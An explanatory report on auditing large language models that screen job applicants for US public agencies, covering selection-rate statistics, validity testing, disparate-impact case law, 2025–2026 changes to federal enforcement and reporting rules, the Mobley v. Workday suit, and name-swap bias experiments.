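# Auditing Language Models That Screen Job Applicants for Public Agencies

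## How agencies screen applicants with language models, and what an audit measures

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text. A screening model is an LLM that an employer uses to summarise, score, rank or reject job applications, or to conduct and score interviews. Public agencies are beginning to use screening models. In an August 2026 memo, the director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised all federal departments to adopt AI throughout the hiring process (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*).

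Auditors test whether a screening model treats applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, and whether its output measures anything the job requires. The two questions need separate tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

An audit also covers more than the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an experiment with 210 résumés, 14 job descriptions and four LLMs, treats readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system: the screening rules, the prompts (the written instructions to the model), the interface where an official makes decisions, and the software's permissions. Changing the prompt or the pass mark may change the results, so an audit that finds no problems in an off-the-shelf model is weak evidence about an agency's installation of it.

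### One application, from announcement to offer

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) describes the federal hiring process in detail, and many state and local agencies follow similar steps under other names. An application for a benefits examiner job can illustrate these steps.

Before anyone applies, the agency carries out a job analysis, a documented study of the job's duties and the abilities they require. OPM requires it to base the qualifications in the announcement on that analysis. The agency also writes interview questions and a crediting plan, a scoring guide that sets how much each kind of experience or skill is worth. A language model can draft all of these documents. A needless requirement in the crediting plan will lower some applicants' scores later, even if the model applies it the same way to everyone. Kupor's memo therefore calls for the drafts to be independently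 validated against the position's actual duties before the agency uses them.

The applicant then sends a résumé and documents that prove citizenship, veteran status or other eligibility. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* include guidance on a two-page limit for résumés. An official checks the résumé and documents against the minimum qualifications and rejects anyone who doesn't meet them. A screening model can find and summarise the relevant passages for the official, or propose a list of applicants to reject.

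Even a model that only summarises résumés needs testing. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of model-written summaries of synthetic résumés, found that the factual parts were stable and that bias tied to the applicant's name was concentrated in the evaluative parts. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, also argue that missing evidence should stay "unknown". A model that treats an unmentioned licence as a failed requirement will reject some applicants who hold it.

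Applicants who meet the minimum qualifications get a rating against the crediting plan. Agencies have often used questionnaires in which applicants rate themselves, but OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* requires them to rely less on these and more on objective measures such as structured interviews and résumé reviews by experts in the occupation. Both take staff time, and Kupor's memo also restates a target of 80 days for the average hire, so a model that scores résumés in seconds is appealing. The memo's main condition for such scoring is that an official should be able to trace each score back to elements of the plan and to the applicant's own answers.

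The scores then determine who goes on the referral list, from which a hiring manager may choose. Under the old "rule of three," the manager saw three names. Category rating, which OPM introduced in 2004, sorted qualified applicants into broad bands such as good, better and best (Nextgov, *OPM implements years-in-the-making update to federal hiring process*, 2025). Under the "rule of many," agencies now give each applicant a numerical score, add veterans' preference, and rank everyone; the manager picks from a predetermined number at the top. *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring through Candidate Ranking* (Hinton, 2026) presents the finer distinctions between candidates as an advantage. They are an advantage only if a difference of a point or two reflects a real difference between candidates, which is a lot to expect of a language model's score.

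Next the manager interviews people on the list. A model may have drafted the questions, and it can also transcribe and score the answers or conduct the interview itself. The background check and the offer come after the interview. Kupor's memo covers a model that reviews the case file before the final offer and flags missing documents or inconsistencies. It requires staff to check the source documents to verify any flag that could keep the candidate from getting the job. The memo has no entry for the background investigation itself.

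### Four ways to build the screen

"AI screening" refers to several kinds of system, each of which produces a different kind of output for an auditor to test.

Of the screening methods, similarity search is based on the oldest idea. Software converts each résumé and the job description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. It then returns the résumés whose embeddings are closest to that of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated such a system with more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. The search scores résumés only by how similar their text is to the job description, without applying stated criteria or giving reasons.

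Direct scoring looks more like what a human rater does. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs the requirements of a teaching post, a résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They asked the models for a prose summary, separate ratings for experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation from 1 (definitely do not hire) to 5 (definitely hire). Someone still has to decide which score counts as a pass, and that choice matters a good deal.

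In pairwise ranking, the model compares two applications at a time and picks the stronger, or abstains if the set-up allows it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way. Comparing every pair among 1,400 applicants would take nearly a million comparisons, but a sorting procedure needs only around 15,000 if the model's choices are consistent. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, none of the three can be ranked first.

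AI interview systems add new material to an applicant's file as well as evaluating what is already there. Some transcribe and score recorded answers, as in the teaching experiment, while others ask the questions by voice or chat and select what to ask next. An audit that starts from the finished transcript will miss errors in the questioning or transcription.

Systems often use these methods in sequence. A fast similarity search cuts thousands of résumés down to a short pool, and a slower LLM re-ranks the pool. One system in Zhao and Wei's review re-ranks only the top 20. They point out that even a perfect re-ranker cannot recover a qualified candidate whom the search never retrieved. An audit of the LLM alone would miss that failure.

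### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

The simplest evidence about group differences comes from comparing selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 1,000 White and 400 Black applicants reach the rating stage. The model advances 300 of the White applicants, or 30%, and 90 of the Black applicants, or 22.5%. The impact ratio is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75.

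That ratio is below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, includes the Guidelines in its regulations. Under them, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The rule's legal force is now in dispute. OPM removed its references to the Guidelines in July 2026, after the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines were unlawful. Most audits still report the ratio. In the example, 96 Black applicants would have had to advance for the ratio to reach 0.8, and 120 for the rates to be equal.

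A gap of 7.5 percentage points might also be luck. To check, pretend that both groups share one true pass rate. The best estimate of it is the pooled rate, 390 out of 1,400, or 27.9%. If that were the truth, the gap between two groups of these sizes would still wobble from one hiring round to the next, with a typical size (the standard error) of

√(0.279 × 0.721 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0265,

or 2.65 percentage points. The observed gap is 7.5 / 2.65, or about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about once in 200 rounds. By convention statisticians call a result significant when it lies more than about two standard errors from zero, so this one qualifies.

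Significance and the four-fifths rule do not always agree, as two variations on the example show.

| Applicants who advance | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 White, 90 of 400 Black | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 30 of 100 White, 9 of 40 Black | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 White, 2,700 of 10,000 Black | 0.90 | 4.7 |

In the middle row, the ratio is just as low as before, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. In the last row, the ratio is well above four-fifths, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A smaller difference, which leaves the ratio at or above 0.8, may still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

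An audit's result also depends on which stages of the hiring process it measures. Three successive stages with an impact ratio of 0.9 each would all pass the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which fails it. A later stage can also offset a gap that the screening model created. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" provision, enforcement agencies will not usually examine the separate stages if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. That may be a sensible way to limit enforcement work, but the overall result can hide what the model is doing.

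### Equal treatment and equal selection rates

Selection rates show how often applicants from each group are selected, but not why the rates differ. To test whether the model responds to race or sex itself, auditors run matched-application experiments, in which they submit applications that are identical except for a cue such as the name and compare the outcomes.

A model can pass that test and still produce the impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose 60% of the White applicants and 45% of the Black applicants hold a certificate that the crediting plan rewards, and the model advances half of the holders in each group and nobody else. It then advances 300 White and 90 Black applicants, as above. Swapping the names on an application changes nothing, because the whole gap comes from the certificate. Whether the gap is fair depends on whether benefits examiners need the certificate.

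In the reverse case, 400 of the 1,000 White applicants and 200 of the 400 Black applicants are qualified, so the Black applicants are the stronger group on average. The model advances 75% of the qualified White applicants and 60% of the qualified Black applicants. Both groups have a selection rate of 30%, and the impact ratio is 1.0. Selection rates alone don't reveal that a qualified Black applicant's chance of advancing is 15 percentage points lower than a qualified White applicant's.

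Gaebler and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now an old model, score 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, then computed impact ratios at different pass marks. With a pass mark of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants, and women more often than men. With a pass mark of 4, the racial pattern reversed, and with a pass mark of 3, the groups passed at similar rates. The estimates at the higher pass marks were imprecise, so the reversal itself is uncertain, but the same scores can evidently produce quite different audit results depending on the pass mark.

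The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the files, but the impact ratios hardly changed. One explanation is that the groups differed in experience or in the quality of their answers. Another is that the remaining text still revealed applicants' race and gender, which a simple statistical model could predict fairly accurately from the redacted files. Gaebler and colleagues regard name-swapping experiments as a conservative test because they would miss bias arising from those remaining clues.

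### Whether the score measures the job

The certificate example depended on whether the job requires the certificate. That is a question of validity, for which the Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. Criterion validity is how well a selection score predicts a later measure of work, such as performance or retention. An auditor would usually report it as a correlation, for example between scores at hiring and supervisors' ratings a year later. Content validity means the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures a trait that matters for success in the job, such as conscientiousness. The Guidelines also warn that evidence good enough to justify using a procedure as a pass/fail screen may not be good enough to justify ranking people with it, which bears directly on the rule of many.

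Evidence of criterion validity takes years to collect, and agencies see the performance of only the people they hired. Researchers therefore often test only whether a model can recognise the better of two résumés when the answer is known in advance. Castleman and colleagues wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required qualifications for a job, then added or removed one to three qualifications to make a stronger and a weaker version. They call success on this test "criterion validity", but the test does not measure job performance, so it is not criterion validity in the Guidelines' sense. A model that fails this test should not be used to screen applicants, but one that passes may still be poor at predicting who will work well.

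Some models appear fair but are poor at telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight public AI platforms. The free version of Grok 3 scored three résumés for one human resources job: 92 for an HR manager, 92 for a bank call-centre manager and 89 for a finance manager. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24. When Webster put Black, Hispanic and White names on the HR and finance résumés, each submitted for its own matching job, Grok's average scores did not change. Grok would have done well in a bias audit because it barely distinguished between applicants, which Webster calls the "Illusion of Neutrality".

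Castleman and colleagues found the opposite failure. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of unequal pairs, but it chose unevenly between groups when candidates were equally qualified. Among the models with such gaps, White men generally fared worst. GPT-5, also from 2025, was right in more than 90% of the unequal pairs and showed negligible differences between groups on the equal ones, so a model can be both accurate and even-handed.

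A model can also be accurate on average but inconsistent on individual applicants. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), the LLM set-ups that were best at ranking stronger candidates above weaker ones still reversed a large fraction of their decisions when the same qualifications were worded differently. Such inconsistency is a poor basis for deciding who gets a government job, even if it doesn't disadvantage any particular group.

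### What sets public employers apart

Most of this applies to any large employer, but government agencies work under further constraints, several of which change what an audit has to check.

A federal regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, requires agencies to fill posts in the competitive service solely on merit and fitness, without regard to political or religious affiliation, marital status or race. Private firms may often hire whomever they like, provided they do not discriminate unlawfully, but a public agency must be able to show that its criteria relate to the job. The validity of those criteria is therefore part of what makes its hiring lawful.

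Veterans' preference deliberately alters the ranking, and Kupor's memo tells agencies to verify, before deployment and periodically afterwards, that AI-assisted rating and referral apply it correctly. The preference also complicates comparisons between men and women. Most veterans are men, so it will tend to raise men's selection rate even if the model is neutral between the sexes. An auditor who wants to isolate the model's effect should calculate selection rates before and after adding the preference points.

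The Constitution also binds public employers directly. Equal protection forbids intentional racial discrimination by government, so an agency cannot just adjust scores by race to reach an acceptable impact ratio. The First Amendment limits hiring based on political loyalty.

Public hiring leaves records that outsiders can sometimes get. OPM's *Delegated Examining Handbook* (2021) has sections on annual self-audits, the procedures for objecting to a candidate or passing one over, and the Freedom of Information and Privacy Acts. Gaebler and colleagues obtained the 1,373 Texas teaching applications through a public records request, which let them test models on real applicants, while many other studies use invented ones. The files did not include the applicants' own statements of race and gender, so the researchers coded both by hand from the interview videos.

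## Disparate-impact law and public employers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress extended it to state, local and federal government in 1972. To prove disparate treatment, an applicant has to show that the employer acted because of one of those traits. Since 1971, courts have also allowed disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent. For these, the applicant has to show that a neutral practice harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. The federal government largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law in 2025 and 2026, but Congress has not repealed it, so an agency can still lose a lawsuit over a screening model's results.

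### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required applicants for its better jobs to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than White ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices and not only at employers' motives. An employer could defend a requirement by showing that it was related to job performance.

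*Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989) made such claims harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had relied on the fact that the cannery jobs were mostly held by non-White workers and the other jobs mostly by White ones. The Court told them to identify the specific practice that caused the difference. It also left them with the burden of persuading a judge that the practice had no business justification. Congress overrode the ruling on that burden in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

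1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, describes much the same sequence in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which attacks current practice. The dispute is over how much each side must prove. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity".

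### The three steps applied to a screening model

In the earlier benefits examiner example, 30% of White applicants and 22.5% of Black applicants passed. That gap, at 2.8 standard errors, would usually be enough to show a disparity, but the applicant must also tie the disparity to a particular practice. This is easy with a paper exam, since everyone took the same one. With a language model, the vendor can update the model or a personnel officer can reword the prompt within a day, and each version might count as a separate practice.

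Whether each prompt counts as its own practice affects the statistical test. Suppose the agency changed the prompt three times during the year, so that four versions each screened a quarter of the applicants at the same pass rates as before. Within each quarter the gap is only 1.4 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about one time in six. If courts treated every prompt as its own practice, an agency could defeat most claims just by editing often. Pooling the four versions, however, can hide one bad version in the average.

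Under the 1991 Act, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. *Mobley v. Workday* is a suit against a maker of hiring software. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that, in an early ruling, the judge treated the use of the company's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single alleged policy, even though its effect might vary between employers. But that ruling decided whether age claims could go forward together, not what counts as a practice under Title VII.

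A sensible test for whether a change creates a new practice would be what the change did. A prompt that gives credit for a new qualification looks like a new practice, but a vendor's update that leaves the agency's instructions alone probably isn't one unless the results shift. The agency needs a log of which model version, prompt and pass mark produced each applicant's score. Without that log, nobody can separate the versions, and an applicant has a good argument for treating them as a single practice.

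At step two, the agency must explain what the score measures. A crediting plan drawn from a job analysis helps because it links each point to a duty. But the evidence must still be about the scores the model actually gives, which may depart from the plan. Unless writing style is part of the job, reversals like those in the study of reworded résumés are hard to defend as job related under any version of the test.

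Screening models may differ most from older tests at step three. A city that wants a different written exam has to commission one, which takes months, but an agency can try another prompt, pass mark or model on last year's applications in a day. The plaintiff's proposed alternative could be a swap between two models like those Castleman and colleagues tested, which were similarly accurate but not equally even-handed. Such a proposal would not settle the matter, because success on invented pairs doesn't prove that the two models predict job performance equally well. The plaintiff would also need the agency's files and model configuration to run the comparison, and usually gets those only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

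### Why so many of the cases involve governments

Governments have long used standard examinations to hire and promote, and they keep the scores, so plaintiffs have data on large groups of people who took the same test. Plaintiffs can also sue public employers under the Constitution. Three of the leading cases concern a police department, a welfare agency and a fire department.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants challenged a written test of verbal ability that the District of Columbia gave to police recruits. Black applicants failed the test about four times as often as White applicants. The Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate effect does not by itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection; the challenger must also prove a discriminatory purpose. A rejected applicant can therefore bring a disparate-impact claim only under a statute, which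 Congress could repeal.

The Court applied the same reasoning in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) to a Massachusetts veterans' preference that kept most women out of the better civil-service jobs. The state had adopted the preference despite its effect on women, not because of it. Title VII also leaves veterans' preference laws in force, so a gap between men and women that comes only from preference points cannot support a disparate-impact claim, though a gap in the model's scores before those points are added might.

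*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) bears most directly on screening. Connecticut gave a written exam to employees who wanted to become welfare eligibility supervisors, and only those who passed could advance. Of the 259 White candidates, 206 passed (79.5%), compared with 26 of the 48 Black candidates (54.2%), an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 White candidates (13.5%), so Black candidates did better overall. The Court ruled five to four that the Black employees who had failed the exam could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the state had denied these individuals the chance to compete. The dissenters thought that a claim based on group statistics should fail when the group's overall result is good.

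After *Teal*, the Uniform Guidelines' "bottom line" provision gives an employer no defence in court. If a screening model rejects Black applicants at a higher rate, an interview panel that later evens up the totals does not fix the problem for the applicants the model rejected.

### Altering a model after seeing group results

The third case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), concerns the opposite danger. New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. White candidates did better on average, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the city had discriminated against them. An employer may discard results because of race only if it has a "strong basis in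 evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates met only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. New Haven also needed strong evidence either that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, and it did not have strong evidence of either.

No Supreme Court case applies *Ricci* to a language model, but the timing of a change would clearly matter. The Court said that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while it designs a test. Under that reasoning, an agency is fairly safe legally if it tries several prompts on old or invented applications, finds that two are equally valid, and picks the one with the smaller gap between groups before the job announcement opens.

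Suppose instead that the agency has scored this year's 1,400 applicants, looks at the totals by race, and reruns the model with a new prompt because too few Black applicants advanced. That is close to what New Haven did. Some applicants will lose their places on the list because of race. The agency would need the same strong basis in evidence, which means proof about validity or alternatives in addition to the 0.75 ratio.

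If an auditor investigates a group's low pass rate and finds that the transcription software garbled certain accents, the agency can correct the transcripts and rescore the applicants. The justification for rescoring is the transcription error, not the group's pass rate. The agency should record the error at the time and apply the correction to every file. It may not set a lower pass mark for one group or add points to that group's scores, whatever the impact ratio, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

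The Office of Legal Counsel would go further than *Ricci* and treat even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites, among other authorities, Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case, but such a dissent is not law. The Office's position would cast doubt on choosing the fairer of two prompts even at the design stage. It also fits poorly with the third step of the statutory test, which makes an employer liable for refusing a less harmful alternative, since Congress can hardly have meant to make adopting one unlawful too.

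### The end of federal enforcement

The federal government began to withdraw from disparate-impact enforcement before it had a written legal theory for doing so. In February 2025 the Justice Department dropped cases against the Maryland State Police, the police department of South Bend, Indiana, and the fire departments of Durham, North Carolina, and Cobb County, Georgia. The previous administration had alleged, among other things, that written tests disproportionately excluded Black applicants and that the physical tests in Maryland and South Bend disproportionately excluded women. The dismissals did not resolve whether the tests were valid.

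Those decisions affect public employers more than they would affect companies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can sue a private firm under Title VII, but only the Justice Department can sue a state or city under it on the federal government's behalf. Once the Department stopped bringing disparate-impact suits, no other federal agency could sue a police or fire department on those grounds.

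Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aimed to remove disparate-impact liability from every field as far as possible, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then planned to close almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. The law firm expects the EEOC to issue right-to-sue letters immediately in future cases of this kind. Such a letter lets an applicant go to court, but the applicant has to find and pay for the lawyers and statisticians.

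### The opinion of 9 June 2026

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The Office answered that they were not.

The Office of Legal Counsel's argument starts from equal protection, under which government may not discriminate by race or push private or public employers to do so. The Office reasons that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who can be sued over its numbers alone has a strong incentive to adjust them. It gives New Haven as the example. To keep the statute constitutional, the Office reads disparate impact as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Under this reading, a plaintiff's statistics count only when the circumstances strongly suggest that the employer meant to discriminate. The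 Office takes this standard from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a section of the Voting Rights Act that way.

Three limits on liability follow:

- **Business necessity.** An employer need show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job related.
- **Causation.** The plaintiff must show, from the first complaint onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity.
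- **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another practice would have less impact and work equally well, with cost taken into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

By this standard, the Uniform Guidelines require far too much. The Office counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study of criterion validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It considers that burden unlawful in itself and believes it further pushes employers towards hiring by race.

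The limit on causation has the best support in existing law. *Wards Cove* required the plaintiff to identify a specific practice, and Congress kept that requirement in 1991. But the opinion does not discuss *Teal* or the exception for processes whose elements cannot be separated, which is the part most relevant to AI systems.

The limit on business necessity is the hardest to reconcile with precedent. The Court struck down Duke Power's requirements of a high-school education and an aptitude test, but the Office now presumes that requirements of these kinds are job related. Congress also put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, and a presumption in the employer's favour removes much of that burden. The Office relies heavily on a 2015 housing case, in which the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.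 But Title VII already requires more than a disparity, since an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job related.

In the opinion's quotation of the statute on alternatives, the Office inserted the words "equally effective" in square brackets. It took them from *Wards Cove*, which quoted a 1988 opinion that only four justices had joined. The 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*.

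*Griggs* is the largest obstacle to the Office's position. The lower courts in that case had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, and the Supreme Court said that lack of intent did not excuse the company. The Office replies that the finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be a fair account of the company, but it reinterprets what the Court said, and only the Court can adopt that reinterpretation. Legal scholars quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) see the Office's opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to do so.

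The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group that supports the opinion, told Bloomberg Government that it removes the main legal tool for diversity quotas. The labour economists in the same report advised employers to keep collecting data, because a company will need it to defend itself in a private suit.

The opinion has little effect on evidence from audits that change only the name on an application. If a model scores the same application lower with a Black name than with a White one, the applicant can argue disparate treatment without relying on the disputed disparate-impact doctrine. It is unsettled whether an agency "intends" a bias it did not know about, but the agency would find it much harder to claim ignorance after an auditor had reported the result.

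### The Uniform Guidelines and the workforce reports

Federal hiring rules changed first. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) rule took effect on 31 July 2026. OPM issued it as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the agency takes comments, in this case for 60 days. Selection procedures for federal jobs must still be job related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, but the rule removes the detailed federal standard for proving that they are, including the four-fifths rule.

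The EEOC has its own copy of the Guidelines, which covers private, state and local employers. In July 2026 it listed separate plans to rescind the interpretive text and the recordkeeping duties, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026). The latest reported step is that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In October the EEOC also voted to rescind related guidance from 2012 on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

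For auditors, the recordkeeping plan may matter more than the loss of the four-fifths rule. They can compare selection rates without a regulation, but only if they have each applicant's race and sex. Seyfarth explains that the recordkeeping duties, together with the EEOC's workforce reports, have given employers a legal basis for collecting that information. An agency that stops asking for it would have to guess from names or videos, as Gaebler and colleagues did with the Texas teaching applicants.

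In July 2026 the EEOC also proposed to end its workforce reports, including the EEO-1, in which companies with 100 or more employees report the race and sex of their workers by job category each year. *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026) lists the other forms in the proposal, including the EEO-4 for state and local governments and the EEO-5 for public schools. The comment period ran until 24 August, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026). On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to end the EEO-1. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes only the company form, so it is unclear whether the EEO-4 also ended.

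Lucas argued that the reports encourage employers to discriminate and that the EEOC can still subpoena figures during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the lone Democratic commissioner, replied that discrimination would be harder to prove without the data. *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule* (Savage and Olson, 2026) quotes former Democratic commissioners and legal counsel who saw little evidence that companies routinely used the figures for quotas. The reports showed investigators where to look, but they could not be used to calculate a screening model's impact ratio because they count employees, not applicants.

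### Who is bound by what

| Source of law | Federal agencies | State and local employers | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII and Supreme Court rulings on it | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Executive Order 14281 | Binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| Office of Legal Counsel opinion | Binding by executive-branch custom | Not binding | Persuasive at most |
| Uniform Guidelines | Removed from OPM's rules | In EEOC rules, rescission planned | Persuasive at most |

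A federal agency therefore follows the opinion's reading of Title VII until a court rejects that reading, and the agency may lose a case despite having followed its instructions. A city has less reason to rely on the opinion. Crowell & Moring state that the opinion does not change employers' obligations, which existing case law still governs.

Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII against public employers at every level of government. If they win, they can get back pay, a job offer or an order to change the practice, but compensatory damages are available only for intentional discrimination. State civil rights agencies can also enforce their states' disparate-impact laws, though not against federal agencies, because Title VII is the exclusive remedy for such discrimination in federal employment.

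Applicants for federal jobs must first file an administrative complaint, and the EEOC changed that process on 7 December 2026. It will no longer consider class claims, and complainants are no longer guaranteed a hearing before an administrative judge. Lucas's stated reason, according to NPR, is speed, as the hearing process takes 442 days on average. People with similar claims can still file a class action in federal court. Challenges to a screening model nearly always concern a group, so the change pushes them towards federal court, which is more expensive.

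Age claims follow separate rules. In 2005, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly does not address them. Judges disagree about whether job applicants can bring these claims or only existing employees can. State agencies are immune from private suits for damages under the Act, but cities and counties are not. Federal law separately bans selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people and are not job related.

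### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's liability

Most agencies will buy screening software, and applicants who suspect bias may never learn how the agency set it up. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued the vendor Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools had screened him out of jobs at many companies because of his race, age and disability.

Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. But she accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, since they had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. The EEOC had backed the plaintiff,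 Mobley, at that stage. It relied on its guidance about AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* describes the proposed group as everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law gives applicants no disparate-impact protection, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that the order that followed on 6 March changed little.

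In the latest ruling, in June 2026, the judge refused Workday's request to dismiss the claims under California law. She found that the company's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for those claims, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. A vendor's location may therefore expose it to state law that the federal reversal doesn't affect.

These rulings concern whether claims may proceed, and Judge Lin has not found that the software discriminated. Their reasoning applies better to some public systems than to others. A vendor whose product rejects applicants for a city looks much like Workday. A company that only supplies a general-purpose model, for which the agency writes the prompt and sets the pass mark, controls much less of the hiring decision and is harder to call an agent. In both cases the agency is still the employer and is responsible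 for the result under Title VII, whether or not the vendor is too.

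## Matched-application experiments on race and gender

An agency can test whether a name alone changes a model's decisions before using the model to screen real applicants. Economists developed this kind of test for human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a callback rate of 6.5%, and reports the same kind of experiment on fourteen LLMs.

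Models are easier to test than employers, who may notice if they receive the same résumé under two names. A model that handles each application separately has no access to the first when it evaluates the second.

### How the experiment works

The researcher first chooses jobs and applications. Gao and colleagues, for example, took about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and wrote four candidate profiles for each, with schools and past employers that suited the job's area and industry.

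To signal race, the researchers made two copies of every profile and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They kept education, work history, age and gender the same.

The researchers then gave the model each copy separately, with the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero so that the same input should produce the same answer.

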